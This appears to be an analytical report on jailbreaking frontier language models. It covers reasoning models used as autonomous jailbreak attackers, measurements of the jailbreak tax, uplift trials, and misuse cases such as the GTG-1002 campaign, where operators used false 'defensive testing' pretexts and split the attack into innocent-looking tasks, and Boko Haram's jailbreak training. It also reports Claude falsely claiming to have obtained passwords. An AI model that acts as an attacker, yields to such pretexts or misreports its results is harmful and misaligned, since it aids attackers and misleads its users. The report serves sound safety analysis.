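Larger models can be harder to jailbreak than smaller ones. *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* reports that the two largest Aloe models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, had jailbreak success rates below 9 per cent across ten kinds of attack, while the smaller models had higher rates. Safety training clearly lowered the rates for the large models compared with the models they were built from, but it raised the average rate for the 8-billion-parameter Llama version from 17 to 22 per cent. Larger models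 may learn more from the same safety training, in which case capability helps developers who do that training. The attacks may also have been simple enough for the small models to follow.

Researchers can test whether a model is refusing a disguised harmful question or failing to understand it by disguising harmless questions in the same way. If the model answers the harmless questions correctly but not the harmful ones, it is refusing. If it gets both wrong, it probably didn't understand the prompts.

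### Capable models as attackers

A capable model can also conduct the attack. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) tested four reasoning models as attackers: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each attacker received a harmful request and general instructions on persuasion, then held a ten-turn conversation with a target model without human help. The study used nine targets and 70 requests, which ranged from mass-casualty attacks to picking a lock. Three judges, which were other models or separate copies of models in the test, rated every reply for harm from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

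The paper's headline success rate of 97.14 per cent "across all model combinations" means that 68 of the 70 requests got a 5 at least once, from any target and with any attacker. It is not the share of conversations that succeeded. Each request was tried with 36 pairings of attacker and target. If every conversation had the same independent chance of success, a 9.4 per cent chance would be enough to produce the headline figure.

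The rates for individual targets are more informative, although each still pools four attackers.

| Target | Requests that got the top harm score from at least one attacker |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.86% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.86% |
| o4-mini | 34.29% |
| GPT-4o | 61.43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |

Claude 4 Sonnet gave top-scoring answers to only two of the 70 requests. An attacker who can choose among targets would use DeepSeek-V3, so the pooled figure is somewhat informative about the market as a whole, but it is almost useless for judging a particular model.

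To check that the conversations caused these failures, Hagendorff and colleagues also put the 70 requests to the targets directly. The highest share of top scores was 4.28 per cent, for DeepSeek-V3. Comparing shares of top scores exaggerates the effect of the attack, because a direct request had one chance of success while four ten-turn conversations offered up to 40. Average scores are a fairer comparison, since extra attempts don't automatically raise an average, and the conversations clearly increased those too. No target averaged above 0.56 when asked directly, while the three effective attackers averaged between 1.70 and 2.19 across the targets.

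The judging is less reliable. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025, preprint) report only moderate agreement among the judges on one of two measures, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.516 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, were also targets of the jailbreak attempts. The researchers checked the accuracy of some answers but could not check them all, so some top scores may have gone to answers that were confident but wrong.

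### Is this "alignment regression"?

Hagendorff and colleagues call their finding an "alignment regression", meaning that successive generations of more capable models may erode safety because people can use the newer models' reasoning to break the safeguards of earlier ones.

Their best evidence is a second control, which used the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3 as the attacker. On ten randomly chosen requests, only four of 900 replies got the top score. The average harm score was 0.885, less than half that of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company. This suggests that reasoning helps an attacker a good deal.

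But Qwen3 235B, which also reasons, averaged 0.55, worse than DeepSeek-V3. It often revealed its tactics to the target, and sometimes departed from its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. It succeeded against at least one target on only 12.86 per cent of requests, compared with 90 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 87.14 per cent for Grok 3 Mini. So reasoning isn't enough to make a model an effective attacker, and one weak non-reasoning attacker can't establish that it is necessary. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated, repeats the 97.14 per cent figure and the claim of regression. It also describes attackers with only a billion parameters that learned by reinforcement learning to jailbreak much larger models, so special training can apparently substitute for general capability.

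Hagendorff and colleagues tested four attackers from roughly one period, so their data can't show whether attackers are improving faster than defences. Testing that regression claim would require running successive generations of attackers against the same targets, and then against targets of their own generation. The most resistant target in their study was one of the newer ones. They found that attacking took fewer resources, but "regression" is a misleading word for this because no model's own alignment got worse.

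Someone had to write and refine the attacking models' instructions, but anyone can reuse them, and running the conversations then takes no skill. The attacking models mostly used the kinds of persuasion listed in their instructions and added little of their own. Such models will probably become better attackers as their general abilities improve, while their targets include older models that nobody is updating.

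Safety training sometimes hindered the attacking models. After a successful jailbreak, DeepSeek-R1 often noted the success and stopped, citing ethical reasons. Developers could train their models to refuse jailbreaking tasks from the start, but users could remove that training from open-weight models.

Developers can defend the target models, too. When Hagendorff and colleagues added an instruction to every message telling the target to refuse if the conversation had been escalating towards harm, only five of 900 attempts by DeepSeek-R1 got the top score. The average peak score per conversation fell from 4.02 to 2.55. They tested the instruction on ten requests, did not let the attacker adapt to it, and did not measure how many harmless conversations it would disrupt. Developers can also use the same attackers to find weaknesses before release.

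### The jailbreak tax

An attacker who gets a model to answer still needs the answer to be right. The jailbreak itself can make the answer worse, for instance if the model has to decode a cipher or stay in character while solving a hard problem. This loss in quality is called the jailbreak tax.

It is hard to measure how much a jailbreak reduces the accuracy of a model's answers to dangerous requests. Few people can grade instructions for a weapon, and outsiders usually have no version of the model without safety training to compare with. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed some models not to answer questions on biology or mathematics and retrained others to refuse them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing safety training and reworded school maths problems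 to involve bombs or drug trafficking. Strange wording alone might reduce accuracy, so they also wrote a version about things like unicorns and used the model's accuracy on that version as the baseline.

They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and calculated

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy.

The jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model answered, so refusals don't count as wrong answers. On school maths, the baseline accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B was 93.9 per cent. An attack in which another model repeatedly rewrote the prompt had a tax of 91 per cent, so the jailbroken model got only about 8 per cent of its answers right. The highest tax in any test was 92 per cent. Other methods, including one that fills the prompt with many examples of the model complying, had almost no tax. ASR and tax had no clear relationship, so an attack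 with a high ASR could produce mostly wrong answers.

Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that capability reduces the jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken. The tax was about as high for Llama 3.1 405B as for the 8B and 70B versions. It also did not rise consistently with the difficulty of the problem. The rewriting attack removed more than 80 per cent of the 70B model's accuracy on the hardest competition maths, and an even larger share on school maths.

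### Does the tax shrink as models improve?

A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about capability in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bounty programme or from expert red-teamers, and 19 used some form of cipher. The models answered multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks, four on biology and one (GPQA Diamond) on science more broadly. For each jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a careful attacker might.

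The average relative loss in accuracy was 33.1 per cent for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7 per cent for Opus 4.6. But the Opus 4.6 figure is for maximum thinking effort, a setting Zhu and colleagues did not use for the other models. Readers can calculate the losses for every model, including Opus 4.6 at the ordinary setting, from the published accuracies.

| Model | WMDP Bio (mostly recall) | GPQA Diamond (most reasoning) | CloningScenarios | Average of all five benchmarks |
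|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 39% | 31% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 14% | 27% | 30% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 24% | 27% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 7% | 18% | 17% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 6% | 17% | 17% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 2% | 6% | 25% | 7.7% |

In a like-for-like comparison, the loss still falls steadily and by a large amount, from 33.1 to 11.4 per cent. Extra thinking accounts for the rest of the decline. These figures may understate the weaker models' losses, because guessing on GPQA's four-option questions gets 25 per cent right. Haiku 4.5 lost 64 per cent of its advantage over guessing, and Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost under 8 per cent.

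This seems to be largely because better models can read disguised requests. When Zhu and colleagues examined GPQA answers from three of the models, decoding success correlated strongly with answering correctly (r = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Wei and colleagues theorize that the ability to read unusual text can open a gap in a model's safety training. The same ability also lets the model give a good answer once an attacker exploits that gap.

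The tax was usually higher on benchmarks that needed more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues measured the need for reasoning by how much a model's score improved when it could reason before answering, which was 1 percentage point on WMDP Bio and 25 on GPQA Diamond. The average relative loss across the models was 12.0 per cent on WMDP Bio and 21.8 per cent on GPQA Diamond. A long disguise may use up effort the model needs for the problem, and one early error can make every later step wrong. The pattern is tentative because it rests on only five benchmarks. At maximum thinking, Opus 4.6 lost little on GPQA but lost a quarter of its score on CloningScenarios, which asks about multi-step laboratory work. The published CloningScenarios scores look like multiples of 1/33, so the benchmark probably has very few questions.

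The disagreement with Nikolić and colleagues may be partly because the two studies tested different ranges of models. Llama 3.1 405B, their largest, scored 82.8 per cent on questions from WMDP's biology set without a jailbreak. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the Anthropic study, scored 82.2 per cent. If the two models are similar in ability, the jailbreak tax may only begin to fall at about the level of ability where the earlier study's range ended.

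The studies also used different kinds of attack. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates that leave the question intact, so a model that recognizes the question can answer it. In the earlier study, the attacks with the highest tax used another model to rewrite the prompt. Nikolić and colleagues told that model not to alter the question, but Huang and colleagues found that rewriting often causes a prompt to drift from its original aim. A more capable target can't recover information lost in the rewriting, so this part of the tax should depend on the attacking model's skill, and a better attacker might remove it.

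### Should a safety case count on the tax?

A safety case is a developer's structured argument that a model is safe enough to release. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to assume in a safety case that a jailbreak will make a frontier model much less capable, unless they have tested the particular model, jailbreak and task.

The evidence for this is limited to five models, all from Anthropic, and to harmless multiple-choice questions. A jailbroken model answering a dangerous question might hedge or leave out a step, and writing a complete laboratory procedure is harder than choosing the right option. For all these reasons, the real jailbreak tax could be higher than the measured one.

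The most important caveat comes from the team's own preliminary test of longer tasks. A version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training worked as a research agent on 30 biology tasks, with and without nine of the jailbreaks. The jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40 per cent on average, with reductions ranging from 1.7 to 75.6 per cent. The team had adapted the jailbreaks only roughly, and an attacker might do much better after some practice. Still, a real weapons project is more like these tasks than a multiple-choice exam, and the paper's title is a stronger claim than this result supports.

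The advice is still sound, because it depends on a weaker claim than the one in the title. A developer can rely on the jailbreak tax only if every jailbreak available to an attacker seriously degrades the model's answers. One good counterexample refutes that, even if it involves only one company's models. Zhu and colleagues found an automated attack that got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers on at least 92 per cent of 25 test requests and lowered the strongest configuration's benchmark score by only about 2 per cent. The average over 28 jailbreaks is less relevant, since an attacker will choose one that works and does little damage.

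The jailbreaks that OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute found for GPT-5.6 also had little or no apparent effect on its cybersecurity scores. In OpenAI's test, the jailbreak tax was under 1 per cent. These tests used long technical tasks, unlike the questions in the Anthropic study, so a high tax on long tasks is not inevitable.

A developer could reasonably use a measured jailbreak tax as one piece of evidence about one attack. Applying the 40 per cent loss from the preliminary agent test as a general discount would be rash, because a better jailbreak could eliminate that loss.

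### Which trends favour the attacker

Newer models resist old attacks better, which is the clearest trend in the defender's favour. This improvement depends mainly on continued spending on safety, since capability itself predicts little of the difference in resistance between models. Capability may make that spending more effective, as it seems to have done for the largest Aloe models, and general attacks succeed less often against models that reason before replying. But a developer who stopped investing could not expect the next model to be safer just because it was more capable.

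Three trends favour the attacker. Capable models can do the persuading that once took a skilled person. Disguising a request in a fixed way now reduces the quality of the model's answers less than it used to. Small models are protected from complicated attacks because they can't follow them, but they will lose this protection as they improve.

The fall in the jailbreak tax (the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken) matters most when the underlying model is also improving. On all five benchmarks, jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking scored higher on average than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak. Across the Claude models, a jailbreak typically reduced accuracy about as much as going back one or two steps in capability. An attacker can therefore offset this loss by waiting for the next model, provided a jailbreak for it exists.

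Better refusals can only partly offset this, because a refused attacker can try again. Retrying is much less useful against a model that doesn't know the answer. As models learn more of the answers, defenders lose that protection and depend more on refusals that hold up under repeated attempts and on detecting people who keep trying.

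## Evidence that a jailbreak would help an attacker

A jailbreak helps an attacker only if the model gives him something he couldn't have got elsewhere. Researchers call this gain uplift, meaning how much further a person gets with a model's help than with the other tools available to them. The most direct way to measure it is to give some people a model and others only the internet, then compare how far they get. Such trials are slow and expensive, and the main published ones used models that are now more than a year old. Evidence about newer models is indirect and comes from tests of what a model can do on its own and from cases in which spies, criminals and terrorists have used one.

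### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial was harmless. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to ask for. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

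The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 people without them (6.6 per cent).

Too few people succeeded to show whether the models made a difference. The ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

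The group with models did better on most of the other outcomes. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models completed the step.

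Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of completing a typical task by 1.42. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and the model gives an 85.5 per cent probability that access helps. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison. One also cannot multiply 1.42 by itself for each step of a longer project. For the three core tasks together, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32.

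The trial's language models ran without safety classifiers, so it comes closer to measuring what a jailbroken model offers than what an ordinary customer gets. But the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the tasks were separate exercises, some of them simplified. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

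### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

The same generation of models helped novices much more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, the novices with models beat experts who had no model.

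The 4.16 figure comes from a small sample. Ten participants without a science background answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without models, and another 47 each typically completed one programming task. All of them knew which condition they were in. Still, the lower end of the interval is well above what those weaknesses alone could plausibly produce. Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards. If they are right, much of the uplift from these models was available without a sophisticated jailbreak.

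One explanation for the gap between the two studies is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, better models may not help novices much more than older ones did.

The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the think tank RAND that tried to separate the two explanations. The analysis used the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory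 notebooks to examine the DNA-assembly task. Participants first had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17 and choose a method for joining them, which needs no manual skill.

The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several pieces and only some of those were right. The notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 whose attempt could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore about 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent under the original count.

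If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly despite bad advice may also have been more careful in the lab. It also covers only one of the three core tasks. Even so, wrong advice seems to have caused a substantial share of the failures that looked like a lack of manual skill.

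Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back in 2025, and that they handle poorly written questions better. The laboratory trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in August 2025. Its result is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with a current model. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models, and better answers to old questions don't prove that more novices would succeed.

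Current models have clear weaknesses in laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics, up to the point where the laboratory had to decide what to do next. It scored each agent's decision against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had done. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 per cent of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 per cent. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment.

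These scores may understate the agents' ability, because a sensible decision that differed from the laboratory's would lose marks. The company that made the benchmark, Gamow Labs, is also looking for partners in this work. In the benchmark, a one-sentence hint was enough to show that the agents had the necessary knowledge. An experienced biologist can supply such a hint and a novice usually can't, so a jailbroken model may give more uplift to people who already have some skill.

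### Tests with the safeguards off

Computer attacks need no manual skill, so a capability test in cybersecurity is closer to the real activity than one in biology. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attacking model starts without passwords and must complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. The institute estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. They were the first two models to complete it.

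Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. But completing 32 steps in a row even occasionally requires high reliability at each step. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, a 20 per cent success rate overall would require about 95 per cent at each step. At 90 per cent per step, only about 3 per cent of attempts would succeed. A modest improvement in reliability can turn a model that almost never completes a long attack into one that sometimes does.

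The simulated network had no defenders or security monitoring, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so a real company with a competent security team would be a harder target. Neither model completed a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system. In July 2026 OpenAI reported a similar limit for GPT-5.6 Sol, which could find vulnerabilities and parts of working exploits but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target without human help. OpenAI rated the model High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical, the highest level in its risk framework. Less than two months later, in *Path to Astra*, the company named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level.

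In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemical and biological weapons, but that it did not reach the company's threshold for help with novel weapons. This is a developer's assessment of its own model, and helping a well-funded group is different from enabling a novice to make a weapon.

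Testers switch the safeguards off to measure what an attacker could do with the model if he got past them, separately from whether he could get past them. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, the judgement on Mythos 5 without safeguards is also an estimate of what a complete jailbreak of Fable 5 would give an attacker. If the model can't do a task with the safeguards off, a jailbreak won't enable it to do that task either.

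The estimate can be too high or too low. A real attacker may get less from the model than the test suggests, because the jailbreak can reduce the quality of the model's work and the developer may close his account halfway through. But an attacker with a larger budget than the testers might do better than they did, since performance on the 32-step simulation kept rising as the institute let the models generate more text. He can also supply knowledge the model lacks, or take over at a step where it keeps failing.

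### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of serious misuse, an espionage campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group was using Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run software and carry out long tasks, to break into computer networks. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 and identified it as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

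The campaign used an ordinary jailbreak. The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked innocent on their own, so Claude worked on them without seeing the wider purpose. Anthropic eventually noticed the campaign because of its sustained activity, which peaked at several operations per second.

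Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In a typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing an exploit and using it, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Humans chose the targets and decided what data to take. They also had to check Claude's results, because it falsely claimed to have obtained working passwords and presented publicly available information as a discovery.

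The 80 to 90 per cent figure measures Claude's share of the labour, not uplift. The state-sponsored group probably had people who could have done much of this work themselves, and it relied on ordinary open-source hacking tools. Claude seems mainly to have let a few operators attack many targets at once. It is impossible to tell from Anthropic's account how many of the break-ins the group would have achieved without a model.

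The account is also hard to verify. Anthropic conducted the ten-day investigation itself, using records that only it holds. It notified the authorities and the affected organisations, but its report names no outside investigator who checked the findings. The company had reason to publicise the case, since it used the report to argue that defenders need capable models too. But it also had reason not to publicise that its own safeguards were bypassed through deception, which makes the basic facts more credible.

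### Criminal use

Anthropic compares the campaign with an earlier one that it discovered in June 2025 and called "vibe hacking". In that case the attackers began with stolen access to private networks, and people directed the work much more closely. The comparison supports Anthropic's claim that attackers were handing more of the work to the model, but two cases investigated by one company are too few to establish a trend. The amount of work a model did is also weak evidence of whether anyone had to jailbreak it.

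The number of reported cases has since grown. Malpedia, a public catalogue of malware and the people behind it, attaches 37 group labels to *Countering misuse of AI*, which Anthropic published in September 2026. The number of labels is not a count of jailbreaks, because criminals also ask for help that a model has no reason to refuse, such as translation or ordinary programming.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, state that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. They mention this in passing and do not explain what the models contributed or who confirmed it. Their statement is evidence that criminals use jailbreaks, but not that jailbreaks made the crimes more successful.

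### Jailbreak training in Boko Haram

Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published a study in July 2026 of how Boko Haram, a jihadist group in northeast Nigeria with two main factions, uses AI. She conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members. The interviews took place in 2025 and 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

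Her interviewees described organised training in jailbreaking. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that foreign operatives linked to Islamic State visited camps between 2023 and 2025, supplied laptops, and taught selected commanders how to prompt models and get around refusals. One session had 30 to 50 attendees. Both factions then set up special units that managed accounts and paid subscriptions, and passed the models' answers to commanders. Each unit had five to 20 members, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. When a model refused, unit members gave it a fictional pretext, asked their trainers for help or tried another company's model.

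The study supports the claim that members got past safeguards at least sometimes. In Juelich's words, quoted by ADF Magazine, users "successfully circumvented some safeguards". But much of what the group asked for, such as advice on vehicle repair and logistics, would not have needed a jailbreak.

The models' contribution is less certain. Former members said that AI had helped them make more powerful explosives and attack with smaller, better coordinated units. HSToday notes that the study does not measure the improvement or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. An enthusiastic account is also not enough to show that AI helped. One faction used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so that its fighters could cross defensive trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot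 for attack planning*.

Juelich relied on what people remembered and chose to tell her. The published accounts of the study mention no chat logs or developer records confirming which requests the models answered. Former members may exaggerate, or credit AI with improvements that came from experience. Still, many of them described the same practices in two rival factions with different trainers, and it is hard to see why they would all invent the training sessions.

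The study is also partly out of date. Most of the use it describes dates from 2024, ASIS International reports, and AI companies say their safeguards have improved considerably since then. ASIS International doubts this, citing a test by Tech Against Terrorism in which models refused only 57 per cent of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases. Even if today's models would refuse the old requests, a group with trainers and several accounts could look for new ways around the refusals.

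### What the record leaves out

The number of known cases depends on more than the amount of misuse:

recorded cases = cases of misuse × share detected × share of those published.

Neither share is known, and both change over time. Anthropic expanded its detection after the GTG-1002 campaign, so its later reports would probably contain more cases even if misuse had stayed the same. Readers therefore cannot conclude from the 37 labels from September 2026 that misuse is rising, or from a short list that it is rare.

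Some attackers are also easier to detect than others. GTG-1002 sent thousands of requests, and the volume helped to expose it. Someone who asks a dozen well-disguised questions about a pathogen over several weeks is much harder to notice, and people who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no records with a developer. Known cases therefore probably overrepresent high-volume computer crime relative to misuse by patient individuals, and the jailbreaks that work best may be the least likely to appear among them.

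Publication introduces another bias, because a company chooses which of its cases to describe and has more reason to publish a dramatic campaign it stopped than a small fraud it discovered too late. Failed attempts also rarely appear in these reports. Without them, nobody can work out what share of attempted jailbreaks succeed in practice, or how often attackers got an answer and then failed for some other reason.

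Interviews can reveal activity that is missing from a developer's logs. Boko Haram's units moved between accounts and companies, so each developer could have seen only part of what they did. But interviews have their own selection problem, since Juelich could speak only to people who had left the group and were willing to talk.

### Whether attackers need the best models

A jailbreak of the best-defended model may add nothing if an attacker can easily find another model that will help. Stronger safeguards would then only send him elsewhere. Boko Haram's units in Nigeria did switch models after a refusal, which supports this objection. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* likewise forecasts that terrorist groups will rely overwhelmingly on commercial models and open-source tools, and that the result will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

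The objection is right about tasks that the alternatives can already do. A jailbreak helps an attacker only to the extent that the jailbroken model enables more than the attacker's next best option. That added help may be close to zero for maintaining a stolen rifle or learning why a frontal assault failed, but it may determine whether the attacker succeeds at a task that only one or two models can complete.

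Several measurements suggest that the most capable models have a real lead over other models. On the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time and the earlier GPT-5.4 52.4 per cent. In *LabBench*, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both met about 41 per cent of the criteria, while Grok 4.7, from a company whose earlier models proved much easier to jailbreak, met 29.6 per cent. *LabBench* has only 20 tasks, so the uncertainty ranges of these scores overlap slightly.

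Open-weight models also lag on broader tests. Artificial Analysis, which combines many benchmarks into one index, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 in September 2026. SiliconANGLE reported that month that Xiaomi put its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 46.3 on the index, ahead of other leading open-weight models. An attacker who had to use the open-weight model would therefore give up a good deal of general ability, although a general index may miss the skill that a particular attacker needs. The gap of about 12 points also does not directly show how many months behind open-weight models are.

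This lead is temporary for any fixed level of capability. Once an open-weight model can complete the 32-step network attack, the safeguards on GPT-5.5 will no longer keep that ability from anyone. Safeguards on the most capable models are therefore best seen as a way to delay misuse, and the delay is worth more if defenders use it. OpenAI considers GPT-5.6 better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks. This gives defenders a chance to repair their systems first, though the company expects this opportunity may narrow. There is no biological equivalent of a software update that protects everyone within a week.

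A developer with weak safeguards can shorten the delay that other developers' safeguards impose on attackers. If the second-best model is almost as capable as the best and much easier to jailbreak, attackers can use it instead, so the best model's safeguards protect against very little.

### Fewer successes and greater harm

Safeguards can improve while the total harm from misuse rises. The expected harm is

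attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × average harm per success.

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts to misuse a model, half of them succeed, and each success does one unit of harm. The expected harm is 50 units. The developer then releases a more capable model with better safeguards. Only 5 per cent of attempts now succeed, but each success does 20 times as much harm. The expected harm is now 100 units, twice as much as before, even though attempts succeed only a tenth as often. To keep it at 50 units, the developer would have needed to cut the success rate to 2.5 per cent.

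| Invented case, 100 attempts | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | 1 | 50 |
| Newer model, better safeguards | 5% | 20 | 100 |
| Newer model, no improvement in safeguards | 50% | 20 | 1,000 |
| Newer model, better safeguards, with blocked attackers returning to the older model | 5%, then 50% | 20, then 1 | 147.5 |

In the third row, the better safeguards still prevent 900 of the 1,000 units of harm. The fourth row adds substitution. The 95 blocked attackers go back to the older model, where half of them succeed and add 47.5 units. Safeguards on the newer model remain valuable in this case because the older model can do much less harm.

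The result depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that the number of attempts stays the same, although a more useful model might attract more attackers and a well-defended one might deter some. It also assumes that each attacker tries only once. If each could make ten independent attempts and stopped after one success, about 40 per cent would eventually succeed against the newer model and nearly all would against the older one. Expected harm would then rise eightfold. Account bans and monitoring, which limit the number of attempts, can therefore matter as much as the chance that any single jailbreak works.

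The example also assumes that the attackers who get through are typical, but they are more likely to be skilled and well funded, and so would do more harm with the same help. The average harm per success could therefore rise because the safeguards had stopped everyone else. An average can also hide the most important possibility, such as an epidemic, which a government would treat differently from a hundred small frauds even if the expected harm were the same.

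The twentyfold increase in harm is the assumption with the least evidence. Capability tests show that newer models can complete attacks that older ones could not, but an attack on a simulated network causes no harm to measure. Better defences could also reduce the harm from each success while models improve. Hong and colleagues' trial measured how many people completed a task, which is only indirect evidence of how much damage they could do. Until someone measures harm per success, the example can show only that a falling success rate is not enough to conclude that misuse is becoming less dangerous.

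## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the rating of jailbreak severity

In June 2026 the US government had to decide how dangerous one jailbreak was, with no agreed way to judge it. The government's decision left Anthropic's customers without access to Claude Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum have since each proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks. The first step in both is to compare what an attacker can do using the jailbreak and what they could already do without it.

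### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. On Thursday night Amazon called administration officials to share a report in which its researchers described a jailbreak, according to Feedbagel's *Amazon alert leads White House to force takedown of Anthropic's Fable 5*, which summarises Axios reporting. Kahn (2026) reports in *Fix this code* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also discussed the jailbreak with the White House by phone. On Friday 12 June Anthropic got 90 minutes' warning, according to AInauten's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, which also summarises the Axios reporting. An export-control directive then arrived at 5.21 p.m. Washington time, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

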